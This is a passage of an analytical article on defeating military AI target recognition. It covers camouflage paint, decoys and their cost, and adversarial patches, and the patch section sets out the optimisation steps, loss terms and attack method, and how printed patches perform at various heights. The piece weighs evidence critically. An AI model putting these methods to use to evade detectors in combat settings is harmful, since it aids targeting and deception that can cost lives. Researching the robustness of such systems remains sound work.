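The other objection is that the drone may use a thermal camera. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection if the drone detects targets mainly by heat. She is mostly right. Dark stripes warm up more than white ones in direct sun, so a faint pattern might appear in a thermal image, but the paint wouldn't change how the engine and exhaust look. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said that the outcome depends on how the drone combines its cameras and on whether the Russians add thermal camouflage to the paint. Janes calls the Hornet's system only "optical", without specifying which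 cameras its recognition software uses.

### No measurement so far

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how the stripes affect a detector or a truck's chance of survival. The Russian blogger thought an effect on modern algorithms unlikely and added that only use in combat would settle the question. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian drone commander, says the paint will not prevent strikes at all. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he gave no figures. Five months later, Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* (2026) still relied on the opinions De Cubber and Humphreys had given in June.

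Videos of burning striped trucks show that the paint sometimes fails, but not how often it works, because a drone that flies past a truck without flagging it produces no video that anyone would post. Measuring the paint's effect requires the number of striped and plain trucks on the same roads as well as the number of each destroyed. If 200 of 1,000 trucks have stripes and so do 10 of the 50 destroyed, the paint has made no visible difference. If only 4 of the 50 destroyed trucks have stripes, striped trucks are being hit at about a third of the rate of plain ones (2% against 5.75%), though they may also be travelling at night or with better escorts. Tochnyi's count covers strikes but doesn't include how many trucks of each kind were on the roads.

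The idea has spread anyway. Infobae reports dazzle patterns on Russian drones, presumably to hinder Ukrainian interceptors. Centrum.cz's *Ruská Baltská flotila maskuje lodě jako „domy s okny“* (2026) describes small Baltic Fleet warships painted with zebra stripes or with house fronts that imitate the harbour behind them, and notes that the effect is also unverified in combat. Paint is cheap enough that an army may use it without knowing whether it works, so its spread is weak evidence that it does.

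The stripes could also backfire. Newdick points out that engineers could train a drone to detect them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only until engineers retrain the model.

### Tyres on aircraft

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed bombers at their bases with rows of old car tyres on the wings and fuselage. According to Newdick, his publication was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that recognise targets by image matching. A seeker of this kind compares its camera image with a stored picture of the target and attacks if the two match closely enough. Tyres break up the smooth, pale surface of the wing,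 which makes the match worse even though the aircraft's outline is still visible.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which oversees military operations in the Middle East, used the tyres as an example in a discussion of AI models and their data. She said that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

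Newdick treats this as confirmation of what the tyres were for. Moore's remark carries some weight because her job gave her access to test results that outsiders don't see, and her phrase "classic unclassified example" suggests that she knew of others. But she was explaining a general weakness rather than reporting a test, and she named no model and gave no error rate. She was also describing models that recognise planes in overhead images, and the seeker in a particular missile may behave differently. It remains unknown whether the tyres ever saved an aircraft.

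### The Marines and the cardboard box

The most repeated story about fooling a military model has even less evidence behind it. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre repeats an account from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a robot to detect people while a squad of US Marines walked around it. The Marines then tried to reach the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted across open ground, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

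The account fits a model trained only on people who walk. A somersaulting Marine is fully visible to the camera, so missing information can't explain the failure. The box hides the body, but the box is plainly visible as it moves across a field, and the model had not been trained to recognize it as a person.

The story is an anecdote, though, based on one official's recollection of one prototype on one day, retold by somebody else. The familiar version leaves out how often the robot detected Marines who walked up to it normally that day, so nobody can tell how much the disguises contributed. The story illustrates how a model can fail but can't be used to estimate how often current models do.

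### A detector against six observers

The best measurements come from the Dutch research organisation TNO and concern camouflaged people rather than vehicles. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a detector could replace the slow and costly trials in which people search for camouflaged soldiers. They used YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector, without retraining it.

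Researchers pasted a picture of one man into two photographs, a bush and sand landscape and a street in Amsterdam, at many positions and at sizes that fitted the distance. His suit took its colours from one of the two scenes, either as a single average colour or as a blotchy fractal pattern, which has similar irregular shapes at large and small scales, as natural scenery does. For each picture, they recorded the detector's score for "person", or zero if it found nobody.

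Six observers then searched 64 of these pictures, each shown four times, and pressed a key when they found the man. They also looked away from him and moved their gaze back until they could just recognise him from the corner of an eye. The wider the angle between their gaze and the man at that point, the more conspicuous he was.

The detector and the observers largely agreed on which pictures were hard. The team used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the pictures in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed and 0 when there is no relation. It was 0.76 between the detector's score and the viewing angle, and −0.65 between the score and the time people needed. The averages show where the two part company:

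| Change to the suit | Detector's score | Viewing angle, bush | Viewing angle, street |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the other scene's colours to matching colours | 0.77 to 0.63 | 6.4° to 5.3° | 7.6° to 6.5° |
| From one plain colour to a fractal pattern | 0.85 to 0.55 | 6.3° to 5.4° | 7.3° to 6.8° |

Matching the colours reduced the detector's score by 18% and the observers' viewing angle by 14 to 17%. The fractal pattern reduced the detector's score by 35% but the observers' viewing angle by only 7 to 14%, and it had no significant effect on how quickly they found the man. These percentages allow only a rough comparison, because the scales differ and the detector's averages include some unshaded suits that the observers never saw. Still, the pattern reduced the detector's score about twice as much as the colours did, without impairing the observers more.

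Most of the disagreement came from one suit, the fractal pattern in bush colours, which had dark, high-contrast blotches. Against the street, the detector scored it lower when the man was near than when he was far away. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that at close range the blotches made an arm or another body part seem to be missing, and that this detector needs most of a body to be visible, while people need only a few parts. The low scores at close range can't come from a lack of information, because the camera recorded more detail there than at a distance, and more than enough to identify the man. The detector's training had not prepared it for how he looked up close.

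The team also filmed a man in Dutch woodland camouflage walking through a forest. The detector found him in the vast majority of 950 frames, but it missed him when he squatted and did much worse when he knelt or stood partly behind a tree. Squatting mainly changed the shape of his body, as the somersaults did in the Marines' story. Observers who saw 14 of the frames found him within 0.75 seconds on average. Their viewing angles agreed moderately with the detector's scores (0.58), but their search times were not significantly related to those scores, probably because he was so easy to find.

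The study is small, and two of its six observers were among its authors. None of the six had a military background, and all knew that every picture contained exactly one person. The detector also had an advantage, because the team counted any score above 0.0001 as a detection. A military system with so low a threshold would overwhelm its users with false alarms. Newer detectors, or one trained on camouflaged soldiers, might not have the same weakness.

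The result supports De Cubber and Humphreys's main point about the striped trucks, that a high-contrast pattern can mislead a detector even when people can still recognise the target. It also suggests a limit that the press reports don't mention. The fractal suits lost most of their advantage over plain ones at a distance, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. A stripe 40 centimetres wide covers eight pixels at a ground sample distance of 5 centimetres, but less than one pixel at 50 centimetres. From far enough away, the stripes blend into grey, and the truck may look like an ordinary grey truck in the image.

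## How do decoys exploit a model, and what do they cost each side?

Paint and nets lower a model's recall, while decoys lower its precision by adding false positives that analysts have to check and gunners may fire at. A decoy's owner can leave a real launcher in the open, even if the model reports it correctly, as long as that report is one of several that look equally credible.

In the odds formula used earlier for concealment, a decoy raises P(x|non-target), the chance that something other than a target produces a given image. In that example, a clear truck image raised the probability of a truck from 1% to about 91%. If the enemy adds two perfect dummies for every truck, the probability falls to about a third, and a better model can't raise it because the images contain nothing that distinguishes trucks from dummies.

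Most decoys are far from perfect, but a crude one can still work because a detector learns only what separated targets from everything else in its training images. If those images showed launchers, trees, sheds and civilian lorries, a long box tilted up on a wheeled chassis may be enough to pass as a launcher. The images included no plywood launchers, so training did not penalise the detector for ignoring hatches, cables or the sheen of steel. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this reliance on very specific features "brittleness". A decoy exploits the same reliance as stripes on a real truck, but it supplies the expected features instead of removing them.

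A model can identify a vehicle in a radar image from the ground around it, as in the earlier example of tanks on gravel and trucks on grass. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that was left. The network named the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, it was correct 63% of the time, against 2.5% for guessing.

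When Shaya tested on scenes absent from training, a network trained on whole images scored 23%, and one trained on only the vehicles scored 31%. The first network had evidently relied on the ground as well. Convincing surroundings might therefore help a decoy, but the experiment doesn't show this, because it included no decoys and the networks had to name a vehicle type for every image, with no option to report that there was none.

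### What a copy has to supply

A decoy has to match only what the enemy's sensors record.

| What the enemy can observe | What plain wood or an inflatable supplies | What the owner must add |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | Most of it, from a distance | Paint and some depth, so that it casts a shadow |
| Heat | Almost nothing like an engine | Heaters and a power supply |
| Radar reflection | A weak echo | Metal reflectors or metallic fabric |
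| Radio emission | Nothing | A transmitter and believable traffic |
| Sound | Nothing | Loudspeakers |
| Movement | Nothing | A crew, and perhaps a working truck |
| Surroundings | Nothing | Tracks, crates and other signs of use |

Decoys can copy a vehicle's shape cheaply because a camera captures less fine detail the higher it flies. At a ground sample distance of 5 centimetres, a bolt 3 centimetres wide is smaller than one pixel. Decoys are easier to spot from closer range, and Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine* reports that drone operators can tell a fake tank from a real one fairly easily. A flat painted copy costs even less but casts no shadow, and the missing shadow is most obvious when the sun is low.

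Heat is harder to fake because fabric and plywood don't warm and cool like several tonnes of metal, so a decoy that looks right at noon may look wrong before dawn. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, reports that the Czech company Inflatech builds heat sources into its inflatable copy of the M270 rocket launcher and uses synthetic silk to imitate the launcher's radar reflection. BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* describes Russian dummy soldiers with heating wire under their jackets, and a Russian firm, Rusbal, that sells radar reflectors and devices that mimic walkie-talkie traffic.

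A few metal corners can produce a bright radar echo, but matching one vehicle's pattern of echoes from every angle is much harder. Decoys for air-defence radars do this electronically. BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* explains that the American MALD, a small air-launched decoy, captures a radar's pulses and sends back altered copies. Delaying the copies makes the decoy appear longer than it is, and another alteration imitates the flicker from a jet engine's spinning blades. In *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) describe wreckage that suggests American forces have used MALDs over Iran.

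People have to provide a decoy's movement and surroundings. A Ukrainian officer's crew may need to dig wheel ruts, stack ammunition crates and put up a toilet, according to the BBC. Robitaille recalls that Serbian forces in 1999 put some inflatable bridges in places without roads, which made them less credible. At the expensive end, one Ukrainian company built a copy of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, on a working truck. A person involved told Ukrainska Pravda (*Destroy me quickly*, 2024) that only the sound of the gears distinguished it from a real one.

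### What the two sides have spent

Ukraine and Russia have used many thousands of decoys. Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel and mining group, said in 2023 that it had given the army more than 250 decoy howitzers and radars. Babaiev, citing The Times, reports in *UK sends decoy tanks to Ukraine to confuse Russian forces* that Britain has sent flat-pack printed decoys, 30 for every five real items.

The prices in the next table come from makers, officials, soldiers and bloggers, nearly all on Ukraine's side. Army Recognition and Kyiv Post relay two of the claims about which weapons the decoys drew.

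| Decoy | Price of decoy | Weapon it reportedly drew | Price of weapon | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stugna anti-tank launcher | $26–104 | About 20 shells | $20,000 in total | Soldier in a video, via Ukrainska Pravda |
| Plywood M777 howitzer | $500–600 | Lancet attack drone | About $35,000 | Volunteer maker, via BBC |
| Inflatable M270 | Up to $100,000 for the maker's products | Iskander-M missile | $3 million | Blogger, via Kyiv Post |
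| Wooden HIMARS | Not given | At least 10 Kalibr missiles | $1–6.5 million each | Ukrainian official, via Army Recognition |

The maker of the plywood howitzers also says that one of them, nicknamed Tolya, survived at least 14 Lancet hits because soldiers kept repairing it with tape and screws. If that is true, a decoy worth about $600 used up some $490,000 of drones. Ukrainska Pravda says the HIMARS decoys drew the ten missiles in the first week, but Army Recognition, quoting the same Washington Post article, says it took a few weeks.

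In purely financial terms, a decoy pays for itself if the chance that it draws a weapon, multiplied by the weapon's price, exceeds the decoy's price. A $550 decoy howitzer breaks even if one in 64 draws a Lancet. A $100,000 inflatable would have to draw three Lancets, or one Iskander for every 30 inflatables. Writing about flying decoys, Sutton observes in *Ukraine Decoy UAV* that decoys tend to cost almost as much as the real thing, in which case an army might do better to buy more of the real thing. Flying decoys need engines and electronics that a plywood gun does not.

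This sum leaves out the most valuable result, a real howitzer that survives because the drone went elsewhere. It also ignores how scarce each weapon is. An army with plenty of Lancets and few targets loses little when it wastes one, but an army with 50 ballistic missiles can't easily replace them at any price.

Russia uses decoy drones in the same way. A Ukrainian air force spokesman told the BBC that about half the drones in recent attacks were imitations, meant to overload air defences and make Ukraine fire a missile at a drone that "costs peanuts". The Associated Press' *Operation False Target* found that a factory in Russia's Alabuga economic zone was making hundreds of these decoys alongside armed drones.

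### Twenty launchers and eighty decoys

To see how decoys use up munitions, suppose an army has 20 launchers in one district and sets up 80 decoys around them. The enemy's detector has a recall of 0.9 and reports 60% of the decoys as launchers. The enemy can make 30 strikes, each of which destroys whatever it hits. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores ordinary false alarms.

| | No decoys | 80 decoys |
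|---|---|---|
| Launchers reported | 18 | 18 |
| Decoys reported | 0 | 48 |
| Precision | 100% | 27% |
| Launchers reached by up to 30 strikes | 18 | About 8 |

The detector still finds 18 launchers, but the enemy now has 66 reports and can act on only 30. If it picks 30 at random, it strikes about 8 launchers (30 × 18/66) and 22 decoys. Without decoys, it would strike all 18 launchers and have 12 strikes left.

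Analysts run out of time in the same way. If an analyst needs 10 minutes to check each report and the launchers move after two hours, the analyst can check 12 reports. Decoys would reduce the number of real launchers among those reports from 12 to about three.

Whenever there are more reports than strikes:

launchers reached = strikes × (recall × launchers) / (recall × launchers + acceptance × decoys)

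Acceptance is the share of decoys the model reports as real. If it falls from 60% to 15%, the model reports only 12 decoys as real, the target list shrinks to 30, and the enemy can strike everything on it. The decoys then waste 12 strikes but save no launchers. A modest improvement in telling decoys from launchers can therefore matter more than any improvement in recall.

The enemy can also raise the score threshold. If this cuts recall to 0.6 and decoy acceptance to 20%, the list shrinks to 12 launchers and 16 decoys, and the enemy hits all 12 launchers instead of about 8. When munitions are scarce, the enemy can therefore destroy more targets with a detector that finds fewer of them, provided that the detector scores real launchers higher than decoys, which it would not do if the decoys were perfect copies.

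Published estimates of this effect are hard to check. Espreso relays a claim that Chinese analysis of the Kosovo war found that three decoys per real target halve losses. If the attacker has too few weapons to hit every real target even without decoys, perfect decoys at that ratio would cut losses to a quarter. Losses would halve if the attacker accepted decoys only a third as often as it recognised real targets. That rate is plausible, but Espreso doesn't explain the basis for the claimed halving.

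### The argument about American air defences

In early 2026, Iran struck radars, satellite communications and aircraft at US bases in five Gulf countries (Scanlon, 2026, *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*). Two American air-defence officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, then argued in a Modern War Institute article that the US Army should copy Ukraine's use of fake Patriot batteries.

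The officers argue that a decoy only has to be good enough to fool the sensors the enemy can use. Jamming and air defences force Russia to rely on cheap drones with low-resolution video, so copies made from painted wood and broken equipment can pass. A team stays near each decoy to move its parts around, and after a strike it acts as if the loss were real. By the time analysts notice the wooden missiles, the real battery has fired or moved. American Patriot units have no decoys and very little training in using them, and permission to use them rests with commanders well above the battery. The officers want battalions and batteries to have the decoys, the training and the authority to use them.

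As evidence, they note that Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. Decoys could explain the discrepancy, but officials may also have exaggerated or counted the loss of one launcher as the loss of a whole system. The same explanations could account for Russia's HIMARS claims, which an American diplomat said in 2022 exceeded the number the US had sent. The article gives no costs and no number of decoys built or hit, and its opening story of a deceived Russian drone crew has no source.

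The officers acknowledge that the Gulf also differs from Ukraine in that the enemy already knows roughly where a permanent base's radar is. Decoys help at such a base only if the real radar can change places with them, or if several copies leave the enemy unsure which one works.

Iran has used decoys too. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*, dummy launchers left American analysts unsure how many real ones their strikes had destroyed. The price comparisons leave out this uncertainty, which keeps commanders from knowing how many more missiles to expect. Claims that Israel bombed aircraft painted on the ground are much weaker. Soha notes that neither Israel nor the US has confirmed them, and NDTV cites experts who doubt that paint could have produced the heat and shadows in the footage.

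### People or software?

Most of the successes described so far involve decoys fooling people. The Ukrainian officer who explained the HIMARS decoys to The Washington Post was talking about Russians watching drone video. The Patriot decoys are meant to fool reconnaissance crews and analysts. In one Ukrainian brigade, a visiting commander mistook decoy M777s for real ones and demanded to know who had deployed them. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine vision could lock onto a target but still relied on people to distinguish one target from another.

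Among Russia's decoys, the flat aircraft painted on its airfields seem to be the ones made to fool software. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*, the airpower analyst Justin Bronk says they were probably meant for attack drones that use simple cameras to recognise aircraft shapes. Africk suggests the same purpose in *Russia adds decoys to air bases near Ukraine*, and notes that the copies are not very convincing in high-resolution images. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked several air bases that had both these decoys and bombers covered in tyres. According to Africk, in *Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers avoided decoy aircraft*, the drones hit real aircraft anyway, and Janes counted 22 damaged or destroyed. He doesn't say whether people or software picked the targets, so the attack provides little evidence about how well the decoys work against models.

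CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* supports both possibilities. It lists decoys among the main problems for automatic target recognition, but also says AI can identify decoys by picking up details that people miss. Decoys may fool some models and not others, or fool a model only until it is retrained. The paper draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers and gives no test figures. None of these accounts describes a trial that tested a detector on real launchers and copies side by side, so there is no measured figure to compare with the 60% in the worked example.

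### How a decoy gives itself away

A decoy that stays still soon looks suspicious. British intelligence noticed helicopters landing on top of painted fighter jets at an airfield in Crimea, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*, which was clearer evidence than any single photograph of the paint alone would have been. After the June 2025 attack, analysts quoted by RBC-Ukraine compared satellite images taken two days apart. The first showed a burned-out bomber, and the second showed an intact one in exactly the same position, with the scorched ground still visible beneath it.

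Avoiding such mistakes takes labour and puts crews near decoys that they want the enemy to bomb. Repairs are still worth the effort. In the worked example, if the owner replaces the 22 lost decoys overnight, the enemy faces 12 launchers among 80 decoys the next day, and its precision falls from 27% to 18%.

A second sensor can expose a decoy built to fool only one, as when a thermal camera shows that a launcher has no warm engine. Analysts who recognise wooden wreckage in strike footage can also label earlier images of the same object as a decoy and train the detector on them. This works only if those images show a visible difference between the decoy and the real object, and a better copy may remove it.

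Careless use of decoys can help the enemy. An anonymous decoy maker for Ukraine's forces told Ukrainska Pravda that indiscriminate use prompts the Russians to scout more thoroughly instead of firing at once. The decoy maker also said, citing unnamed military experts, that proper use could cut equipment losses by 30 to 50%.

A decoy can still help protect a real weapon after the enemy has recognised it. The BBC describes Ukrainian crews who fire a real mortar, then quickly replace it with a copy. An enemy that has learned to ignore the copy may also ignore the real mortar when the crew brings it back.

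## How does an adversarial patch work, and does it survive outdoors?

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that a computer has adjusted to lower a detector's score for the object that carries it. The pattern is calculated using a particular model, whereas the stripes on Russian trucks seem to be based on a guess about what confuses software. Patches pasted into image files can cut detection to almost nothing, but results with printed patches have been mixed. One team measured large drops in a detector's score from 40 and 60 metres up, another saw the effect disappear above about 30 metres, and a third found no successes on scale models within the height range it studied.

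### Computing the pattern

Training adjusts a model's weights until its boxes fit the labels. To compute a patch, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the colours of the patch instead. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, did this to hide cars from a detector that works on overhead images. Their software starts with random colours and then repeats five steps:

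1. It takes a photograph of the place where the cars will be and pastes the patch onto every car in it.
2. It turns each pasted patch by up to 20 degrees at random and varies its size, brightness, contrast and noise, to imitate imprecise placement, the printer and the light.
3. It runs the detector and records the highest score anywhere in the picture.
4. It adds penalties for colours that a printer can't produce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.
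5. It calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would change this total, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it.

For one picture, the total is:

L(P) = max S(P) + δ × NPS(P) + γ × TV(P)

P is the patch, and S(P) is the set of "objectness" scores that the detector gives all its candidate boxes with the patch in the picture. An objectness score is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. Repeatedly lowering the highest score makes the car that stands out most harder to detect, and then does the same for the next one.

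The non-printability score (NPS) is the sum of the distances between each patch pixel's colour and the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. With red, green and blue each on a scale from 0 to 1, a pure red pixel (1, 0, 0) whose nearest printable colour is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) adds √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.24, to the score.

TV is total variation, which penalises fine texture. In each colour, a pixel that differs by 0.3 from its neighbour in one direction and by 0.4 from its neighbour in the other adds √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 to TV. Du and colleagues set the penalty weights δ and γ to 0.01 and 2.5.

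The steps run over hundreds of photographs with new random changes each time, so the computer searches for the patch with the lowest average L across all those photographs and changes. Without the averaging, the pattern might work in one photograph but fail when the car turned a little.

Averaging also weakens the attack. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured this effect in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, using a simulated city and a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They computed a separate 2-metre patch for each of 24 overhead views, and all 24 succeeded, even when limited to printable colours. A single printable patch, computed to work for every vehicle, height and position, succeeded in 42% of the same views. A published picture of a vehicle vanishing under a small patch is therefore weak evidence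 unless the same patch also worked on other pictures.

The penalties have less obvious effects. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied γ in digital tests of the same objective. With no penalty on fine texture, their patch reduced the detector's score by 33% on average. The reduction was 81% at γ = 1 and 47% at γ = 40, where the patch was almost a plain colour. Fine texture probably disappears when the software shrinks the patch to fit a car in the picture, so a patch that relies on it is weak even before printing.

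Shrestha and colleagues measured their printer's colours instead of using the usual list of printable colours. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the colours came out 46% less vivid on average. Restricting the patch to these duller colours made it stronger against three of six ordinary segmentation models and weaker against two of four detectors. They tested whether the duller colours or the smaller number of colours explained these results, and neither did.

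Du and colleagues trained a roof patch in simulated rain, snow and fog to make it more robust outdoors, but this made it less effective. It reduced the score by 60% instead of 71% on their street scene, and it did worse even in simulated bad weather. Woo and Lee reach the same conclusion, but their own figures give some reason to doubt it. Their weather-trained patches reduced the detector's mAP more in all six comparisons, for example to 4.1% instead of 6.0% for a roof patch in clear conditions. A patch can evidently lower the average score somewhat less and still cause more missed cars, which are what an attacker would care about.

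### With and without the target model

Step 5 requires the detector itself, because the software has to trace how each pixel of the patch affects the score. An attacker with an exact copy can make a *white-box attack*. An attacker without access to the model makes a *black-box attack* by training a substitute, computing a pattern on that and hoping the pattern causes the same errors in the real model. Researchers call this *transfer*.

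The RAND experiment on small pictures, in which accuracy fell from 73% to 8% or 18%, also included cases between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every number in the image by the same small amount, up or down, whichever direction increases the model's error:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

Here ε is the size of the shift, and the gradient gives each number's effect on the error. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that each number has a weight of 0.1 in the model's score and that the attacker shifts each by 0.01. If all the shifts push the score the same way, they change it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 3.1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change it by about 0.06. A computed change too faint to notice can therefore do far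 more damage than ordinary sensor noise.

| What the attacker has | Model's accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself (white-box) | 8% |
| Its training data and design, but not its weights | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Keeping the model secret made little difference, since an attacker who knew nothing about it still did most of the damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures may be so alike that any substitute model trained on them ends up resembling the real one. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy under the black-box attack rose only from 18% to 20%. An army attacking an enemy's drone would probably have data much less similar to the enemy's. A printed patch would also change only the few pixels it covers.

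### What distance leaves of the pattern

A patch 2 metres wide spans about 36 pixels at a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres and covers roughly 1,300 pixels in total. At 56 centimetres, it spans fewer than four pixels and covers about 13. Shrestha and colleagues' software stored the pattern as a grid of 256 by 256 coloured squares, so each image pixel averages about seven squares in each direction at 5.6 centimetres and about 70 at 56 centimetres. At the coarser resolution, almost none of the computed pattern reaches the detector.

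In the simulated camera, 5.6 centimetres corresponds to a height of about 40 metres. The next table shows how often the printable patch hid a vehicle from the segmentation model when the camera was almost directly overhead. The pixel widths are calculated from the camera's field of view.

| Height | Width of the patch in the image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75 to 47 pixels | 69% |
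| 30–40 m | 47 to 36 pixels | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 36 to 28 pixels | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 28 to 23 pixels | 4% |

The attack had almost stopped working while the patch was still more than 20 pixels wide. The viewing angle also mattered. Over all heights, the attack succeeded 29% of the time when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical and never beyond 60 degrees, where a flat roof looks less than half as deep as it does from above. The time of day had less effect, with success rates from 11% to 17%.

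Whether a patch works depends on the camera's lens as well as its height. A lens with ten times the focal length gives the same ground sample distance from 400 metres as the simulated camera did from 40, so a patch might work against a distant drone with a long lens but fail against a nearer one with a wide lens. The attacker can't choose the enemy's lens and can only make the pattern bigger. Covering 36 pixels at 56 centimetres per pixel takes a patch 20 metres wide, which no truck can carry. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against long-range surveillance, which limits the method to stationary targets.

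### Printed patches on cars, a Jeep and scale models

Du and colleagues printed their patches on coated paper and tested them on three cars. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Some patches measured 119 by 84 centimetres and lay on the car's roof. Others were made of three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around a space the car could drive into. The figures below give the detector's average score with the patch as a share of its average score without it, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

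| Place | Car | Patch on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Grey | 25–34% | 43% |
| Street | White | 20–29% | 75% |
| Car park | Grey | 51% | Not tested |
| Car park | White | 75% | Not tested |
| Car park | Blue | 21% | Not tested |

If a car scores 0.9 without a patch, keeping 25% of that score leaves it at about 0.23, well below a reporting threshold of 0.5. Keeping 75% leaves it at about 0.68, so the detector still reports the car. The attack therefore worked well in some settings and hardly at all in others. For example, when parked in the sun with a patch on its roof, the white car kept 29% of its score on the street and 75% in the car park. The camera, the height and the patch itself all differed between the two places, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

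In digital tests, the strips reduced scores by an average of 81%, compared with 71% for the roof patch, but they did worse outdoors. Woo and Lee report the same reversal and plausibly attribute it to positioning. A roof patch stays in place on the car, whereas a small parking error or a change of viewpoint disrupts the arrangement of strips on the ground. However, only their digital results are new. Their outdoor scores and frame counts are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom they cite for the table, so the two papers describe one outdoor experiment.

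Other researchers are more optimistic about patterns placed around the target. In *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) claim strong results in real scenes and good transfer between detectors without covering the object. They reason that aerial detectors rely heavily on an object's surroundings. This agrees with the radar experiment described earlier, in which a network identified missing vehicles from the ground around them.

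RAND's test was closer to military use. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property with buildings, thick foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They gave the attacker full knowledge of all three detectors, and in digital tests the patches reduced detection to nearly zero.

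Outdoors, the results were much weaker. At about 100 feet (30 metres), the patches caused the detectors to draw two boxes on parts of the Jeep instead of one correct box around it. Both boxes would count as errors in an mAP calculation if neither overlapped enough with the true one, but the patch would have failed to hide the Jeep from an analyst, who would still see two boxes on it. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly and even this effect disappeared. The report shows sample frames but gives no outdoor detection rates, so readers can't calculate how much the digital and physical results differed.

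Shrestha and colleagues tested their printed patch indoors and on a driveway using two die-cast model vehicles, since a small model nearby can fill as many pixels as a full-size truck far away. They photographed each model with and without the patch from the same position, and 21 pairs of pictures corresponded to heights within the range of their simulation. The detector found the vehicle in every picture, with or without the patch.

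With no successes in 21 attempts, the team could exclude only true success rates above about 13%, at 95% confidence. If the patch works with probability p each time, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which equals 5% when p is 0.133. The success rate in simulation from nearly overhead was 12.1%. If printed patches had the same true rate, 21 straight failures would still occur about 7% of the time.

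Even this limit is probably too low, because the formula assumes 21 independent attempts and the pictures came from only seven camera positions. Treating each position as one attempt raises the limit to about 35%. The patch also succeeded once in a picture that the team excluded because it corresponded to a height below the range. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing their limit for full-size vehicles outdoors, where materials, surface finish, air and drone movement all differ.

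### Why the tests disagree

The three teams measured different outcomes. Du and colleagues reported average scores, Zhang and colleagues looked at the bounding boxes, and Shrestha and colleagues counted a success only when the detector lost the vehicle. A drop in score from 0.9 to 0.68 would therefore count as an effect for Du and colleagues but as a failed attack for Shrestha and colleagues. The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, though, because the average score in the scale-model test fell by only 0.024, and most of that drop came from one camera position.

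How the attackers prepared probably matters more. Du and colleagues had access to the detector and computed each patch from hundreds of photographs of the street or car park where they later tested it, taken from the same height. Zhang and colleagues also had access to their detectors, but ran the digital tests on the image collections used to train them. Two of those collections contained satellite images of towns. They then tested in the desert, where the ground, height and angle kept changing. Shrestha and colleagues used a simulator to compute their patch against both a segmentation model and a detector, then tested it on objects that were not in the simulator.

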